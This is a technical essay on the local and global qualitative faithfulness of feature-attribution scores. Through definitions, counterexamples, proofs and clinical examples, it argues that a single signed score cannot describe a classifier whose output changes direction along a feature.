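# Local and Global Qualitative Faithfulness of Feature Attributions, and Why Locally Monotonic Classifiers Defeat Single-Score Explanations

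## Classifiers, feature scores and what a sign is taken to mean

A feature attribution is a common way to explain a single prediction by a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and outputs a probability, such as the chance of heart disease. The attribution gives each fact a positive or negative number. Readers take the size of the number to show how much the fact mattered, and the sign to show whether it raised or lowered the probability.

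"Pushed" can mean several things. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) distinguishes two of them. A score's sign may be right only for small changes around the case at hand (local qualitative faithfulness) or however far the feature moves (global qualitative faithfulness). Many models' outputs rise with a feature in one region and fall with it in another, so no single sign can be right everywhere for them.

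*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the score for age is −0.22. This means roughly that the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The doctor can't conclude from it that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. The paper shows a patient for whom the predicted risk falls as age rises, even though the age scores of similar patients rise with age.

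People do draw the second conclusion. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. They showed each person the feature scores for one applicant and asked what would happen to the prediction if a given feature increased and the others stayed the same. The scores alone don't determine the answer, but four of the nine inferred one from the scores' signs and sizes. One of them reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and the applicant should raise them. Potyka and colleagues take a negative score to mean that raising the feature lowers the probability, which would lead to the opposite advice.

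Xuan and colleagues followed the nine interviews, a small sample, with an online study. In it, 54 participants saw only the scores and a short note on what they convey. They correctly answered "cannot tell from this explanation" on 28.7% of the questions that the scores leave open, and correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that the scores settle. An earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), found that participants inferred whether a feature had counted for or against a prediction from an explanation that did not include this information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects specialists' misreadings from published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the amount of its score.

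### Classifiers and monotone behaviour

A *feature* is one measured property of a case, and an *input* is the list of all k features, x = (x₁, …, xₖ). A *probabilistic classifier* is a function C that takes an input and assigns each possible label a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. For a loan, the labels might be "repays" and "defaults". A decision is usually made by picking the most likely label or setting a threshold on the probability. The scores discussed here explain the probability, and a feature can change the probability a lot without moving it across the threshold. Potyka and colleagues work with features that vary continuously, like income or blood pressure, so it makes sense to talk about raising one slightly.

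Logistic regression is the easiest classifier to see through. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum z through the logistic function

φ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 comes out as 0.5, large positive sums come out near 1, and large negative sums near 0.

Suppose a bank predicts the probability of repayment by applying the logistic function to z = 0.04 × income − 0.1 × debt − 0.6, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 10 has z = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. Earning 10 more would raise it to about 0.60. For an applicant who earns 100 and owes 10, the same increase in income raises the probability only from about 0.92 to 0.94. The size of the effect varies a lot between applicants, but more income always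 raises the probability and more debt always lowers it. This is because the logistic function always rises with z, so the sign of each feature's coefficient gives the direction of its effect for every applicant.

A classifier is *monotone* in a feature if the probability never falls, or never rises, as that feature increases, and the direction is the same at all values of the other features. For example, a model whose predicted risk rises with age for patients with angina and falls with age for everyone else is not monotone in age, even though the direction is consistent for each patient.

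Features whose healthy values lie in the middle of their range break the condition more simply. Potyka and colleagues mention body weight and blood pressure, where a model may reasonably treat both extremes as warning signs. They also mention latitude and longitude in models of property demand, since neighbouring areas can differ in popularity for reasons unrelated to distance. Predicted demand could then rise and fall many times as latitude or longitude increases.

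### Where the scores come from

An *attribution method* is also a function that, for a given classifier and label, takes an input and returns a vector of k signed scores, one per feature. Because the scores depend on the input, the same feature may get a positive score for one applicant and a negative score for another.

The meaning of a sign also depends on which label the score is for, because with two labels, whatever raises one probability lowers the other. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines scores for problems with many labels through the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a plus means that raising the feature makes the predicted label less likely. For problems with two labels, it uses the probability of the positive class, so a plus means that raising the feature makes that class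 more likely, as most people would expect.

The method in that paper is the gradient score, which is the slope of the probability at the input in the direction of each feature. A positive score means that a slight increase in the feature raises the probability.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input and runs the classifier on each. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the scores.

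*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the actual feature values one at a time, and gives each feature a score equal to the resulting change in the expected prediction, averaged over every possible order.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients, which needs a baseline input, such as an all-black picture for an image classifier. For each feature, the method adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the total by the feature's change between the two.

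These calculations are quite different, but the conventions for reading their results do little to distinguish them. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the usual convention for SHAP, in which the absolute value shows importance and the sign shows the direction of the contribution, so an age score of −0.59 points toward the negative class. Ribeiro and colleagues present LIME scores as evidence for or against a prediction. When their example model predicts that a patient has flu, sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. Readers can't tell from either description what happens to the prediction when a feature's value increases.

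### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model does and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, want explanations to be both, but treat the two as separate problems.

Researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness, according to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing models. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it would give the judge no reason for doubt.

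The same paper describes an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. So neither a user's approval nor a user's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. The paper argues that asking people to judge faithfulness directly doesn't work either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

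Faithfulness also concerns the model, not the world. A faithful negative score for blood pressure describes the model's behavior, and a doctor who took it as evidence of how blood pressure affects the heart would need a separate argument with its own causal assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the reading "one unit changes the prediction by the score" as this kind of causal mistake. That seems a little too sweeping, since the reading is roughly right about the model if the score is a gradient and the unit is small enough. This defense does not apply to SHAP scores.

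### Why an accurate approximation is not enough

A popular way to check whether an explanation is faithful is to treat it as a small model and measure how well it predicts the original model's outputs near the input. LIME, for example, looks for a simple model that matches the classifier in the neighbourhood of the explained input. Ribeiro and colleagues call the result "locally faithful" when the match is good, and they are clear that a good local match does not imply a good match elsewhere. However, this approach has problems even near the input.

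Potyka and colleagues illustrate this with a credit-scoring example. In the data, credit scores correlate strongly with income, and most people from a particular ethnic group have low incomes. A classifier trained on these data may have learnt to give everyone in the group a low score. A *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to explain the classifier, may predict its outputs very well from income alone. The surrogate then gives ethnicity no weight, so the explanation makes a biased classifier look unbiased.

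As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the group, and 95 of those 100 have low incomes. The classifier approves people who have a high income and are outside the group, while the surrogate approves everyone with a high income. They disagree only on the five high earners from the group, so the surrogate is 99.5% accurate. Only those five cases could reveal the discrimination, yet they lower the surrogate's accuracy by just half a percentage point. Drawing test cases from realistic data makes the problem worse, as Potyka and colleagues point out, because income and ethnicity are correlated there. Changing the ethnicity of a high earner from the group while keeping their income the same would expose the discrimination, because the classifier's output would change.

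A surrogate can also wrongly suggest that a model uses a protected characteristic. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) considers models that use criminal history and age to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the datasets it discusses, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black, although the model never used race. Accuracy doesn't reveal this error or the one in the credit case, where an accurate surrogate conceals the model's use of a protected characteristic.

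Potyka and colleagues therefore require that positive scores go only to features with a positive influence on the output, and negative scores only to features with a negative influence. This is the qualitative half of their theory, and the quantitative half concerns the size of the scores.

### Three questions about one sign

"Positive influence" still needs a definition. For the bank's applicant who earns 40 and owes 10, someone might use the sign on income to answer at least three different questions.

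Local qualitative faithfulness concerns which way the probability moves when a feature changes slightly from its present value. For the applicant's income, a slight increase raises the probability, and the gradient score is positive.

Global qualitative faithfulness concerns the direction in which the probability moves over the feature's whole range. In the logistic regression example, that direction is again up, but only because logistic regression is monotone. Consider instead a patient with low blood pressure and a model that treats both extremes as risky. A small rise in pressure lowers the predicted risk, but a large enough rise increases it. Neither a plus nor a minus sign describes both changes, so no score for this patient's blood pressure can be globally qualitatively faithful.

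The sign of a feature's score can be taken to mean that the feature's present value raised or lowered the probability compared with a reference case. Suppose the reference applicant earns 60 and owes 10, and the bank's model gives that applicant about 0.69. Our applicant gets 0.5 and differs only in income, so SHAP and integrated gradients both give income a score of about −0.19 when the reference applicant is the only baseline. If the reference applicant earned 30 instead, the score would be about +0.10. The sign changes even though the applicant and the model stay the same, and more income would raise the applicant's probability in either case.

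The interviewee who read a minus as "too low, raise it" would have been right about this bank, unlike a reader who took it to mean that more income hurts. But the interviewee's rule isn't always reliable. Low and high blood pressure can both raise the predicted risk above that of a healthy reference patient. Both then get a plus, even though one patient needs the pressure raised and the other needs it lowered.

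## Local and global qualitative faithfulness defined

Potyka and colleagues express the local and global readings of a score's sign as conditions on a classifier's probabilities. C(x) is the probability of a given label at input x, and sᵢ(x) is the score of feature i at that input. (x₋ᵢ, v) is x with feature i set to v.

Under their Definition 1, an attribution method is *locally qualitatively faithful* to C if, for every input x and every label, there is a distance ε > 0 such that the following holds for every feature i and every other value v of that feature with |v − xᵢ| < ε:

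- if sᵢ(x) > 0, then C(x₋ᵢ, v) > C(x) when v > xᵢ, and C(x₋ᵢ, v) < C(x) when v < xᵢ;
- if sᵢ(x) < 0, then C(x₋ᵢ, v) < C(x) when v > xᵢ, and C(x₋ᵢ, v) > C(x) when v < xᵢ.

If this holds for every ε > 0, the method is *globally qualitatively faithful*. The distance limit then no longer applies, so v can be any value the feature can take.

In words, a plus means that higher values of the feature give a higher probability than the input has, and lower values give a lower one. A minus means the reverse. Both cases fit into one inequality, which has to hold whenever the score isn't zero:

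sᵢ(x) · (v − xᵢ) · (C(x₋ᵢ, v) − C(x)) > 0.

### The parts of the definition

Faithfulness in this sense is a property of a method rather than of a single explanation. The definition covers all inputs and labels, so one wrong sign at one input makes the method unfaithful to that classifier. But a loan applicant has only their own scores, so it matters more to them whether the inequality holds at their own input and how far from that input it continues to hold. The *valid range* of a score is the distance from the input within which its sign gives the right comparison.

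The distance ε comes after the input in the definition, so it can differ between inputs, and it only has to be positive. For one patient, the sign for blood pressure might hold for changes of up to 40 points, and for another, only for changes of up to a thousandth of a point. A locally faithful method could give blood pressure a positive score for both. The scores don't include ε, so neither patient could tell from them how large a change the sign holds for.

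ε also comes before the feature, which means that one distance has to serve all features at once. This makes no difference to whether a method passes, because there are finitely many features and the smallest of their separate distances works for all of them. But it makes the shared distance a poor summary. Suppose the sign for income holds for changes of up to 10,000 dollars, and the sign for the ratio of debt to income holds for changes of up to 0.2. The shared ε is then 0.2, which for income is 20 cents. A separate valid range for each feature is more informative.

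The inequalities are strict, so a feature that never affects the probability must have a score of zero. A positive or negative score would require the probability to change. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list this as a separate desirable property called Dummy. Any method that satisfies Definition 1 also satisfies Dummy.

### A classifier that turns at zero

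Potyka and colleagues test the definition on a classifier with a single feature, C(x) = φ(x²), where φ is the logistic function. They have anomaly detection in mind, so x is the deviation of a measurement from its usual value, and a large deviation in either direction is suspicious. With a probability threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags any deviation larger than about 0.92.

The probability falls as x rises towards 0, then increases. At x = −0.5 it is φ(0.25) ≈ 0.562, at 0 it is 0.5, and at 1 it is φ(1) ≈ 0.731. A minus is locally faithful at −0.5, since a small increase in x lowers the probability and a small decrease raises it. It isn't globally faithful, because the probability is higher at 1 than at −0.5. A plus isn't globally faithful either, because the probability is lower at 0 than at −0.5.

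Because φ is strictly increasing, a value v gives C(v) < C(x) for a negative input x exactly when v² < x², that is, when v lies between x and −x. The minus is correct for all of these values and for everything to the left of x. It first fails at v = −x, where the two probabilities are equal, so its valid range is 2|x|. This is 1 at −0.5, 0.2 at −0.1 and 0.02 at −0.01. At 0 the valid range is zero for either sign, because the probability is higher on both sides, which makes a plus wrong to the left and a minus wrong to the right, however small the change.

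Therefore, no single ε works for all inputs here, unless the method assigns no signs near 0. Potyka and colleagues argue for this by comparing the input −ε/2 with the value ε. These are 1.5ε apart, though, and the valid range at −ε/2 is exactly ε, so their example doesn't break the condition. Moving the input to −ε/4 fixes the example. The valid range is then ε/2, and the value ε/2, which is only 0.75ε away, gives a higher probability than the input.

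The same pattern occurs outside classification. In *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) apply these definitions to networks of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1, and a formula calculates its final strength by taking the others into account. In one of their networks, raising a certain argument's initial strength weakens the conclusion up to 0.5 and strengthens it after that. Raising it from 0.2 has a negative overall effect for values up to 0.8, a range that is again twice the distance to the turning point.

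The factor of two depends on the curve being symmetric. For continuous curves in general, a sign stops being valid where the curve first returns to its starting height, which can be soon after the turn if the far side is steep.

Faithfulness also depends on the feature's domain. If the feature in φ(x²) were the absolute size of a deviation, it could never be negative, and the probability would rise over its whole range. A plus would then be globally faithful at every input, including 0, where there would be no lower values to compare.

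### What a zero can hide

Both conditions in Definition 1 apply only to nonzero scores. A method that gives every feature a zero at every input therefore satisfies the definition for every classifier, locally and globally, without explaining anything. A method can also satisfy it by giving nonzero scores only where the sign is easy to get right, and zeros elsewhere.

Potyka and colleagues conclude that φ(x²) has no globally qualitatively faithful attribution method. But Definition 1, read literally, allows one that scores everything zero. Their conclusion is right for any method that must give a positive or negative score at −0.5.

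The loophole also allows the kind of misleading explanation that motivated the theory. In the paper's credit-scoring example, the surrogate hides the classifier's bias by giving ethnicity no weight. Ethnicity isn't a continuous feature, but the share of an applicant's neighbours who belong to a particular ethnic group is. If the classifier lowers the probability of approval as this share rises, an attribution of zero to that feature hides the bias and is still consistent with Definition 1.

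Definition 2 closes the gap by adding a condition on zero scores. A method is *strongly* qualitatively faithful if it satisfies Definition 1 and a zero score guarantees that C(x₋ᵢ, v) = C(x). The local version requires this equality for all v within some distance of the input, and the global version requires it for every value of the feature. The neighbourhood feature's zero score violates this condition because changing the feature changes the probability. The condition is the converse of Dummy, and together they require that a feature gets a zero score exactly when it has no effect.

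This requirement is hard to meet. Around x = 0, the classifier φ(x²) is not increasing, decreasing or constant, so no positive, negative or zero score is faithful there, even locally. This one input rules out a strongly faithful method for the classifier.

Kampik and colleagues respond by keeping the condition on zeros only in their global version. In their local version, a zero can mean either that the feature has no effect or that its effect changes direction at this point, and a reader can't tell which. Potyka and colleagues are not very worried about this for smooth classifiers, since the probability changes slowly near a turning point. This holds near 0, where moving the feature to 0.1 raises φ(x²) only from 0.5 to about 0.5025. But this is the only feature the anomaly detector has, and a reader who took its zero to mean "irrelevant" would be badly wrong about what happens at 1.

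Monotone classifiers can also fail the strong version. Suppose a bank estimates the probability of repayment as φ(z), where z = 0.04 × (income − 50) for incomes below 50 thousand dollars, z = 0 for incomes from 50 to 70, and z = 0.04 × (income − 70) above that, so more income never lowers the probability. An applicant who earns 60 has a probability of 0.5, and small changes to their income don't affect it. A positive or negative score would require a strict change, so the score has to be zero, which is locally correct. But a zero score is globally strongly faithful only if no income would change the probability, and an income of 90 would raise it to about 0.69. So no score for this applicant is globally strongly faithful.

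The problem is worse for an applicant who earns exactly 50. Earning 40 would lower the probability to about 0.40, so a score of zero is wrong. A positive score is also wrong, because earning 60 would leave the probability at 0.5. Even the local strong version therefore fails at the ends of a flat stretch.

Potyka and colleagues note the problem with flat stretches and propose assuming that the classifier is either strictly monotone or constant in each feature. A strongly faithful method then exists, which gives each feature a plus, a minus or a zero depending on whether the classifier is increasing, decreasing or constant in that feature. They add that every locally faithful method is strongly faithful under this assumption. This can't be right, because a method that scores every feature zero is locally faithful to a strictly increasing classifier without being strongly faithful.

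Flat stretches are not rare, either. A decision tree sorts inputs by thresholds ("is income above 50?") and gives the same output to all inputs in the same group. Its output therefore changes in steps, as does the average of many trees. At almost every input, tiny changes don't affect the output, so the only locally faithful score is zero for every feature, including the ones that drive the predictions. Definition 1 suits such models poorly, and the theorems of Potyka and colleagues apply only to differentiable classifiers, which have no steps.

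Replacing the strict inequalities with "at least as high" and "at most as high" would let the applicant who earns 60 have a globally valid plus. But a feature with no effect could then also have a plus or a minus, because both weak comparisons hold when nothing changes.

### Rising at a point and rising around it

Potyka and colleagues introduce the definition with the idea that a classifier should be monotonically increasing in a feature with a positive score. The formal condition is weaker because it compares other values of the feature only with the input's value, not with each other.

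Calculus has the same distinction. The Czech Technical University teaching text *Monotonicity of real functions* defines a function as "increasing at a" if its values just to the right of a are higher than f(a) and those just to the left are lower. This is Definition 1's condition for a plus. According to the text, being increasing at a doesn't imply that the function is increasing or decreasing at any other point, however close to a.

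An example from Aslaksen, in *Calculus and Counterexamples*, shows how far apart the two ideas can be. Let

f(x) = x + 2x² sin(1/x), with f(0) = 0,

and let the classifier be φ(f(x)). Since φ always rises, comparing probabilities comes to the same thing as comparing values of f.

Dividing by x gives f(x)/x = 1 + 2x sin(1/x). The second term is at most 2|x| in size, so the ratio tends to 1 as x shrinks, and the slope of f at 0 is 1. The same bound keeps the ratio positive whenever |x| is below 1/2. For larger |x|, the number 1/|x| is at most 2, so its sine is positive and the ratio is too. Therefore f(x) is above f(0) for every positive x and below it for every negative x, so a plus at the input 0 is valid at any distance.

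And yet f is monotone in no interval around 0. Away from 0 its slope is

f′(x) = 1 + 4x sin(1/x) − 2 cos(1/x).

At x = 1/(2πn), where n is a whole number, the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so the slope is −1. At x = 1/((2n + 1)π), the cosine is −1 and the slope is 3. Both kinds of points approach 0 as n grows, so f both falls and rises within every interval around 0. Between x = 0.15 and x = 0.17, for example, f drops from about 0.167 to about 0.147. Both values are above f(0), so the plus at 0 remains correct, but the correct sign at 0.159 is minus.

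Trained classifiers rarely behave this wildly. If the slope varies continuously and is positive at the input, it stays positive on some interval around the input, so the function rises there, as *A function whose derivative at 0 is one* explains alongside a similar counterexample. However, a milder form of the gap is common, in which a sign is valid over a range where the curve turns. For φ(x²) at −0.5, the minus sign is valid up to 0.5, although the probability starts rising at 0.

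To infer a global sign from local signs, we need the local sign at every value. If a function is increasing at every point of an interval, then it is increasing on the interval, and *Monotone Functions Part 1* (2012) proves this without assuming continuity. Take two points a < b, and move right from a for as long as the function stays at or above f(a). Because f is increasing at a, this stretch has some length. Suppose it ended at a point α before b. Because f is increasing at α, f(α) is at least as high as the values just before it, and so at least f(a). The values just after α are at least f(α), so the stretch would continue past α, a contradiction. The stretch must therefore reach b, and f(b) is at least f(a). The strict version works the same way.

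If a locally faithful method gives a feature a plus at every value in its range, with the other features fixed, each of those pluses is also globally valid. An ordinary explanation contains the sign at only one of these values.

### One feature at a time

"Global" in Definition 1 refers to the range of one feature, with everything else about the case held fixed. For example, the classifier C(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁ · x₂) has two features. With x₂ fixed at 0.5, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 increases the probability from about 0.62 to 0.73, and the probability keeps rising as x₁ does. With x₂ fixed at −0.5, the same change lowers the probability from about 0.38 to 0.27, and it keeps falling as x₁ rises. When x₂ is 0, x₁ has no effect.

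The sign of x₂ is therefore a globally faithful score for x₁, and even a strongly faithful one. By symmetry, so is the sign of x₁ for x₂. But the classifier isn't monotone in either feature, because the direction of each one's effect depends on the other. Potyka and colleagues say that no attribution method can be globally faithful for a non-monotonic classifier, and cite φ(x²) as an illustration. The product classifier is a counterexample to this claim. The problem for a global sign is a change of direction along a single feature while the others are fixed.

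Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, developed a plot that illustrates this. It has one curve for each case in a dataset, showing the model's output as one feature varies and the others keep their actual values. Global faithfulness for that feature depends only on the shape of each case's curve.

In a simulation of 1,000 cases, the outcome fell by 5 for each unit increase in a feature X₂ when another feature, X₃, was negative, and rose by 5 otherwise. Plotting a fitted model's prediction against X₂ for each case gave two groups of nearly straight lines, one rising and one falling. Their average was close to flat, which wrongly suggests that X₂ doesn't matter. Under the simulated rule, the correct sign for X₂ is minus when X₃ is negative and plus otherwise, and it holds over the whole range of X₂.

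Goldstein and colleagues found something similar in real data on Boston house prices. Their random forest, an average of many decision trees, predicted the median home value of a census tract. The predicted value tended to rise with the age of the homes in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall with age in tracts whose homes had fewer. Two tracts with homes of the same age could therefore need attributions of opposite sign for age, and both could be correct.

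The definition doesn't cover changing several features together. For example, C(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂) gives a probability of 0.5 at the input (0, 0). With x₂ fixed at 0, the formula reduces to φ(x₁), so a plus for x₁ is valid at every distance and therefore globally valid. The same goes for x₂. Raising either feature alone to 1 lifts the probability to about 0.73, but raising both to 1 lowers it from 0.5 to φ(−1), which is about 0.27.

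### Signs and sizes

The definitions so far concern only direction. Potyka and colleagues call a method *quantitatively* faithful if the size of a score also reflects how strongly the feature affects the output. Formally, they require small changes in the output to be proportional to the scores. Multiplying a feature's score by any positive number doesn't change its qualitative faithfulness, so a method can get every direction right and still rank the features in the wrong order. Monotonicity doesn't help much with sizes. In the bank's logistic regression model, a $10,000 increase in income helps an applicant earning $40,000 nearly four times as much as one earning $100,000, although income should get a positive score for both.

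Qualitative faithfulness differs from Demand Monotonicity, although Potyka and colleagues treat them as the same idea. Demand Monotonicity, as Sundararajan and Najmi define it, requires that if a function never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score should not fall either. It compares scores at two inputs, while qualitative faithfulness relates the score at one input to the probabilities around that input.

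In the bank's model, a score can satisfy one definition without the other. Relative to the reference applicant who earns 60, an income of 40 gets a score of about −0.19 and an income of 50 gets −0.09. This score grows with income, as Demand Monotonicity requires, but its negative sign is not qualitatively faithful, because more income raises the probability. The gradient score is correctly positive at every income, but it violates Demand Monotonicity because it shrinks from 0.010 at an income of 40 to about 0.003 at 100.

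Most tests called faithfulness tests measure magnitudes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several that aren't equivalent. One removes the features with the largest scores and measures how far the prediction drops. Another checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction, and any method with that property built in passes trivially.

Direction and size can also come apart in experiments. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measures them separately, for features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the internal activity of a neural network. In a test on 100 sentences, SHAP scores for the individual sentence beat averaged scores on both measures. When the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence, the advantage in importance disappeared and the advantage in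 direction remained. ("Local" and "global" in that paper mean scores for one example and scores averaged over many, which has nothing to do with how far a feature moves.)

A test of the sizes of scores can miss wrong signs. *Faithfulness correlation*, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes to Bhatt and colleagues, replaces random sets of n features with baseline values and correlates the resulting drop in output with the sum of those features' scores. Suppose a model's output is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. With n = 2, the three possible drops are 3, 4 and 5. The scores 1, 2 and 3 give the same sums, so the correlation is 1. Subtracting 10 from each score changes the sums to −17, −16 and −15. The correlation is still 1, even though all three scores are now negative and raising any feature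 raises the output.

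## Why one signed score cannot describe a classifier that changes direction

For some classifiers, no calculation can give a feature a globally faithful sign, because the probability falls over part of the feature's range and rises over another. This problem is separate from poor calculation, which can also give a feature the wrong sign.

### The argument

1. At a given input, a feature gets one score. If the score isn't zero, it has one sign.
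2. Global faithfulness makes that sign a claim about every other value of the feature. In particular, every higher value has to give a higher probability than the input does if the sign is a plus, and a lower one if it is a minus.
3. As the feature increases from its value at the input, the probability first drops below its starting level and later climbs above it.
4. The drop makes a plus wrong and the climb makes a minus wrong, so no positive or negative score is globally faithful at this input.

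This happens with the anomaly detector φ(x²) at the input −0.5. The probability is lower at 0 than at −0.5, which rules out a positive score, and higher at 1, which rules out a negative score.

The problem isn't limited to one badly chosen input. Fix all features but one, and let g(v) be the probability when that feature has the value v. Suppose that g falls and then rises, so that g(b) is lower than both g(a) and g(c) for some a < b < c. At b, neither sign works, because the probability is higher on both sides. Either a or c fails too:

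- If g(c) is at least g(a), no sign works at a. A minus there would need g(c) to be lower than g(a), and a plus would need g(b) to be higher.
- If g(c) is lower than g(a), no sign works at c. A plus there would need g(a) to be lower than g(c), and a minus would need g(b) to be higher.

So at least two of the three values have no valid sign, although the third may have one. The same holds for a curve that rises and then falls, with the inequalities reversed.

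The argument rules out only nonzero scores, and the method that scores everything zero still satisfies Definition 1. Potyka and colleagues' conclusion that φ(x²) has no globally faithful method therefore needs the word "strongly".

A method that gives a plus or a minus wherever one is globally valid, and a zero everywhere else, does too. For φ(x²) it again gives only zeros, because x and −x always have the same probability, but for other classifiers it can give some pluses or minuses.

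### When a globally faithful sign exists

A *line* is a set of inputs that differ only in one feature. A globally strongly faithful attribution method exists for a classifier if and only if every label's probability is strictly increasing, strictly decreasing or constant along each line.

If the condition holds, we can satisfy Definitions 1 and 2 by giving the feature a positive score on every line where the probability increases, a negative score where it decreases and a score of zero where it is constant.

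For the other direction, suppose a globally strongly faithful method exists. Take any line and any two values u < v on it, and again let g be the probability along the line.

- If the score at u is positive, then g(v) > g(u). The score at v can't be zero, because that would require g(u) = g(v). It can't be negative either, because a minus at v would require the lower value u to give a higher probability. So the score at v is positive.
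- If the score at u is negative, the same reasoning with the inequalities reversed shows that the score at v is negative.
- If the score at u is zero, then g(v) = g(u). A plus or a minus at v would require the two to differ, so the score at v is zero.

All scores on the line therefore have the same sign. If they are positive, g(v) > g(u) for every pair u < v, so g is strictly increasing. If they are negative, g is strictly decreasing, and if they are zero, g is constant.

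The proof doesn't assume a continuous classifier, so it also covers decision trees. A tree's output changes in steps, so it can't be strictly monotone in a continuous feature. A tree therefore meets the condition for such a feature only if its output doesn't depend on that feature.

The proof also treats each feature separately. A classifier that turns in blood pressure can still have globally valid signs for age.

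Potyka and colleagues assume that the classifier is strictly monotone or constant in each feature, which is stronger than necessary. The exact condition lets the direction depend on the other features, as it does for φ(x₁ · x₂). Continuity limits this freedom. For example, a continuous model might predict that a home's value rises with age if it has many rooms and falls with age if it has few. As the number of rooms gradually decreases, the difference between the predictions for an older and a younger home goes from positive to negative, so at some point it is zero. At that number of rooms, the prediction isn't strictly monotone in age, so it has to be constant, which means that age has no effect there. A trained model is unlikely to satisfy this requirement exactly. Near the crossover, its predictions will probably rise over some ages and fall over others.

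The Individual Monotonicity axiom in *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on attributions for financial models, requires a feature's score to be at least zero if the model's slope in that feature is never negative. When scores are measured against a baseline, this can only make sense for feature values at or above the baseline, since an income below the reference applicant's gets a negative score even when more income always helps. If the slope changes sign, the axiom doesn't constrain the score.

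### Fitted models that turn

Turns are easiest to see in an additive model. It adds up the values of a separate curve for each feature, then applies the logistic function if the output is a probability. A feature's curve is the same for every case, so one turn in it breaks the condition on every line for that feature.

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used neural networks to learn these curves and trained a model this way to predict death in intensive care. The predicted risk is lowest at a systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) near 120 and rises on both sides. It also drops a little just above 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start more aggressive treatments at those levels. For heart rate, the risk is lowest between 60 and 80 beats per minute. Other features have curves that don't change direction, such as the score on a coma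 scale, where risk only falls as the score improves.

Risk can also change direction outside the healthy range. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to three datasets covering three decades of intensive care at one hospital. The risk of death is low when blood sodium is between 135 and 145, and rises on either side. Above 150 it starts to fall, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. Neither a plus nor a minus at 145 can therefore describe the effect of higher sodium, because the risk is higher at 150 but lower above 155.

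The second turn probably occurs because sicker patients get more treatment. The use of water and electrolyte replacement increases at about the level where the risk starts to drop. Lengerich and colleagues look for such turns automatically by testing where the slope of a curve changes sign. They search only for peaks, since valleys usually mark a healthy range. This seems a sensible way to find suspicious medical practice, but a single global sign describes a valley as badly as it describes a peak.

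A higher body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is associated with a lower death rate for some people and a higher one for others. In *Association of BMI with overall and cause-specific mortality*, Bhaskaran, dos-Santos-Silva and colleagues (2018) studied 3.6 million adults in England. For those who had never smoked, they fitted a model with one slope below a turning point and another above it. The death rate was lowest at a BMI of 25. Each additional 5 points of BMI multiplied the rate by 0.81 below 25 and by 1.21 above it.

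Suppose a classifier predicts death within a fixed period and ranks otherwise identical people by this rate. At a BMI of 20, the rate is 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 times the minimum, and it returns to that level at a BMI of about 30.5, so a minus at 20 is valid up to 30.5. A minus at 24 is valid only up to about 26.1. But a plus at 40 is valid over the study's whole range, from 15 to 50, because even a BMI of 15 has a lower rate than a BMI of 40. In this model, globally valid signs exist only above a BMI of about 36, so a method that gives a plus to people above that level and a zero to everyone else would satisfy Definition 1.

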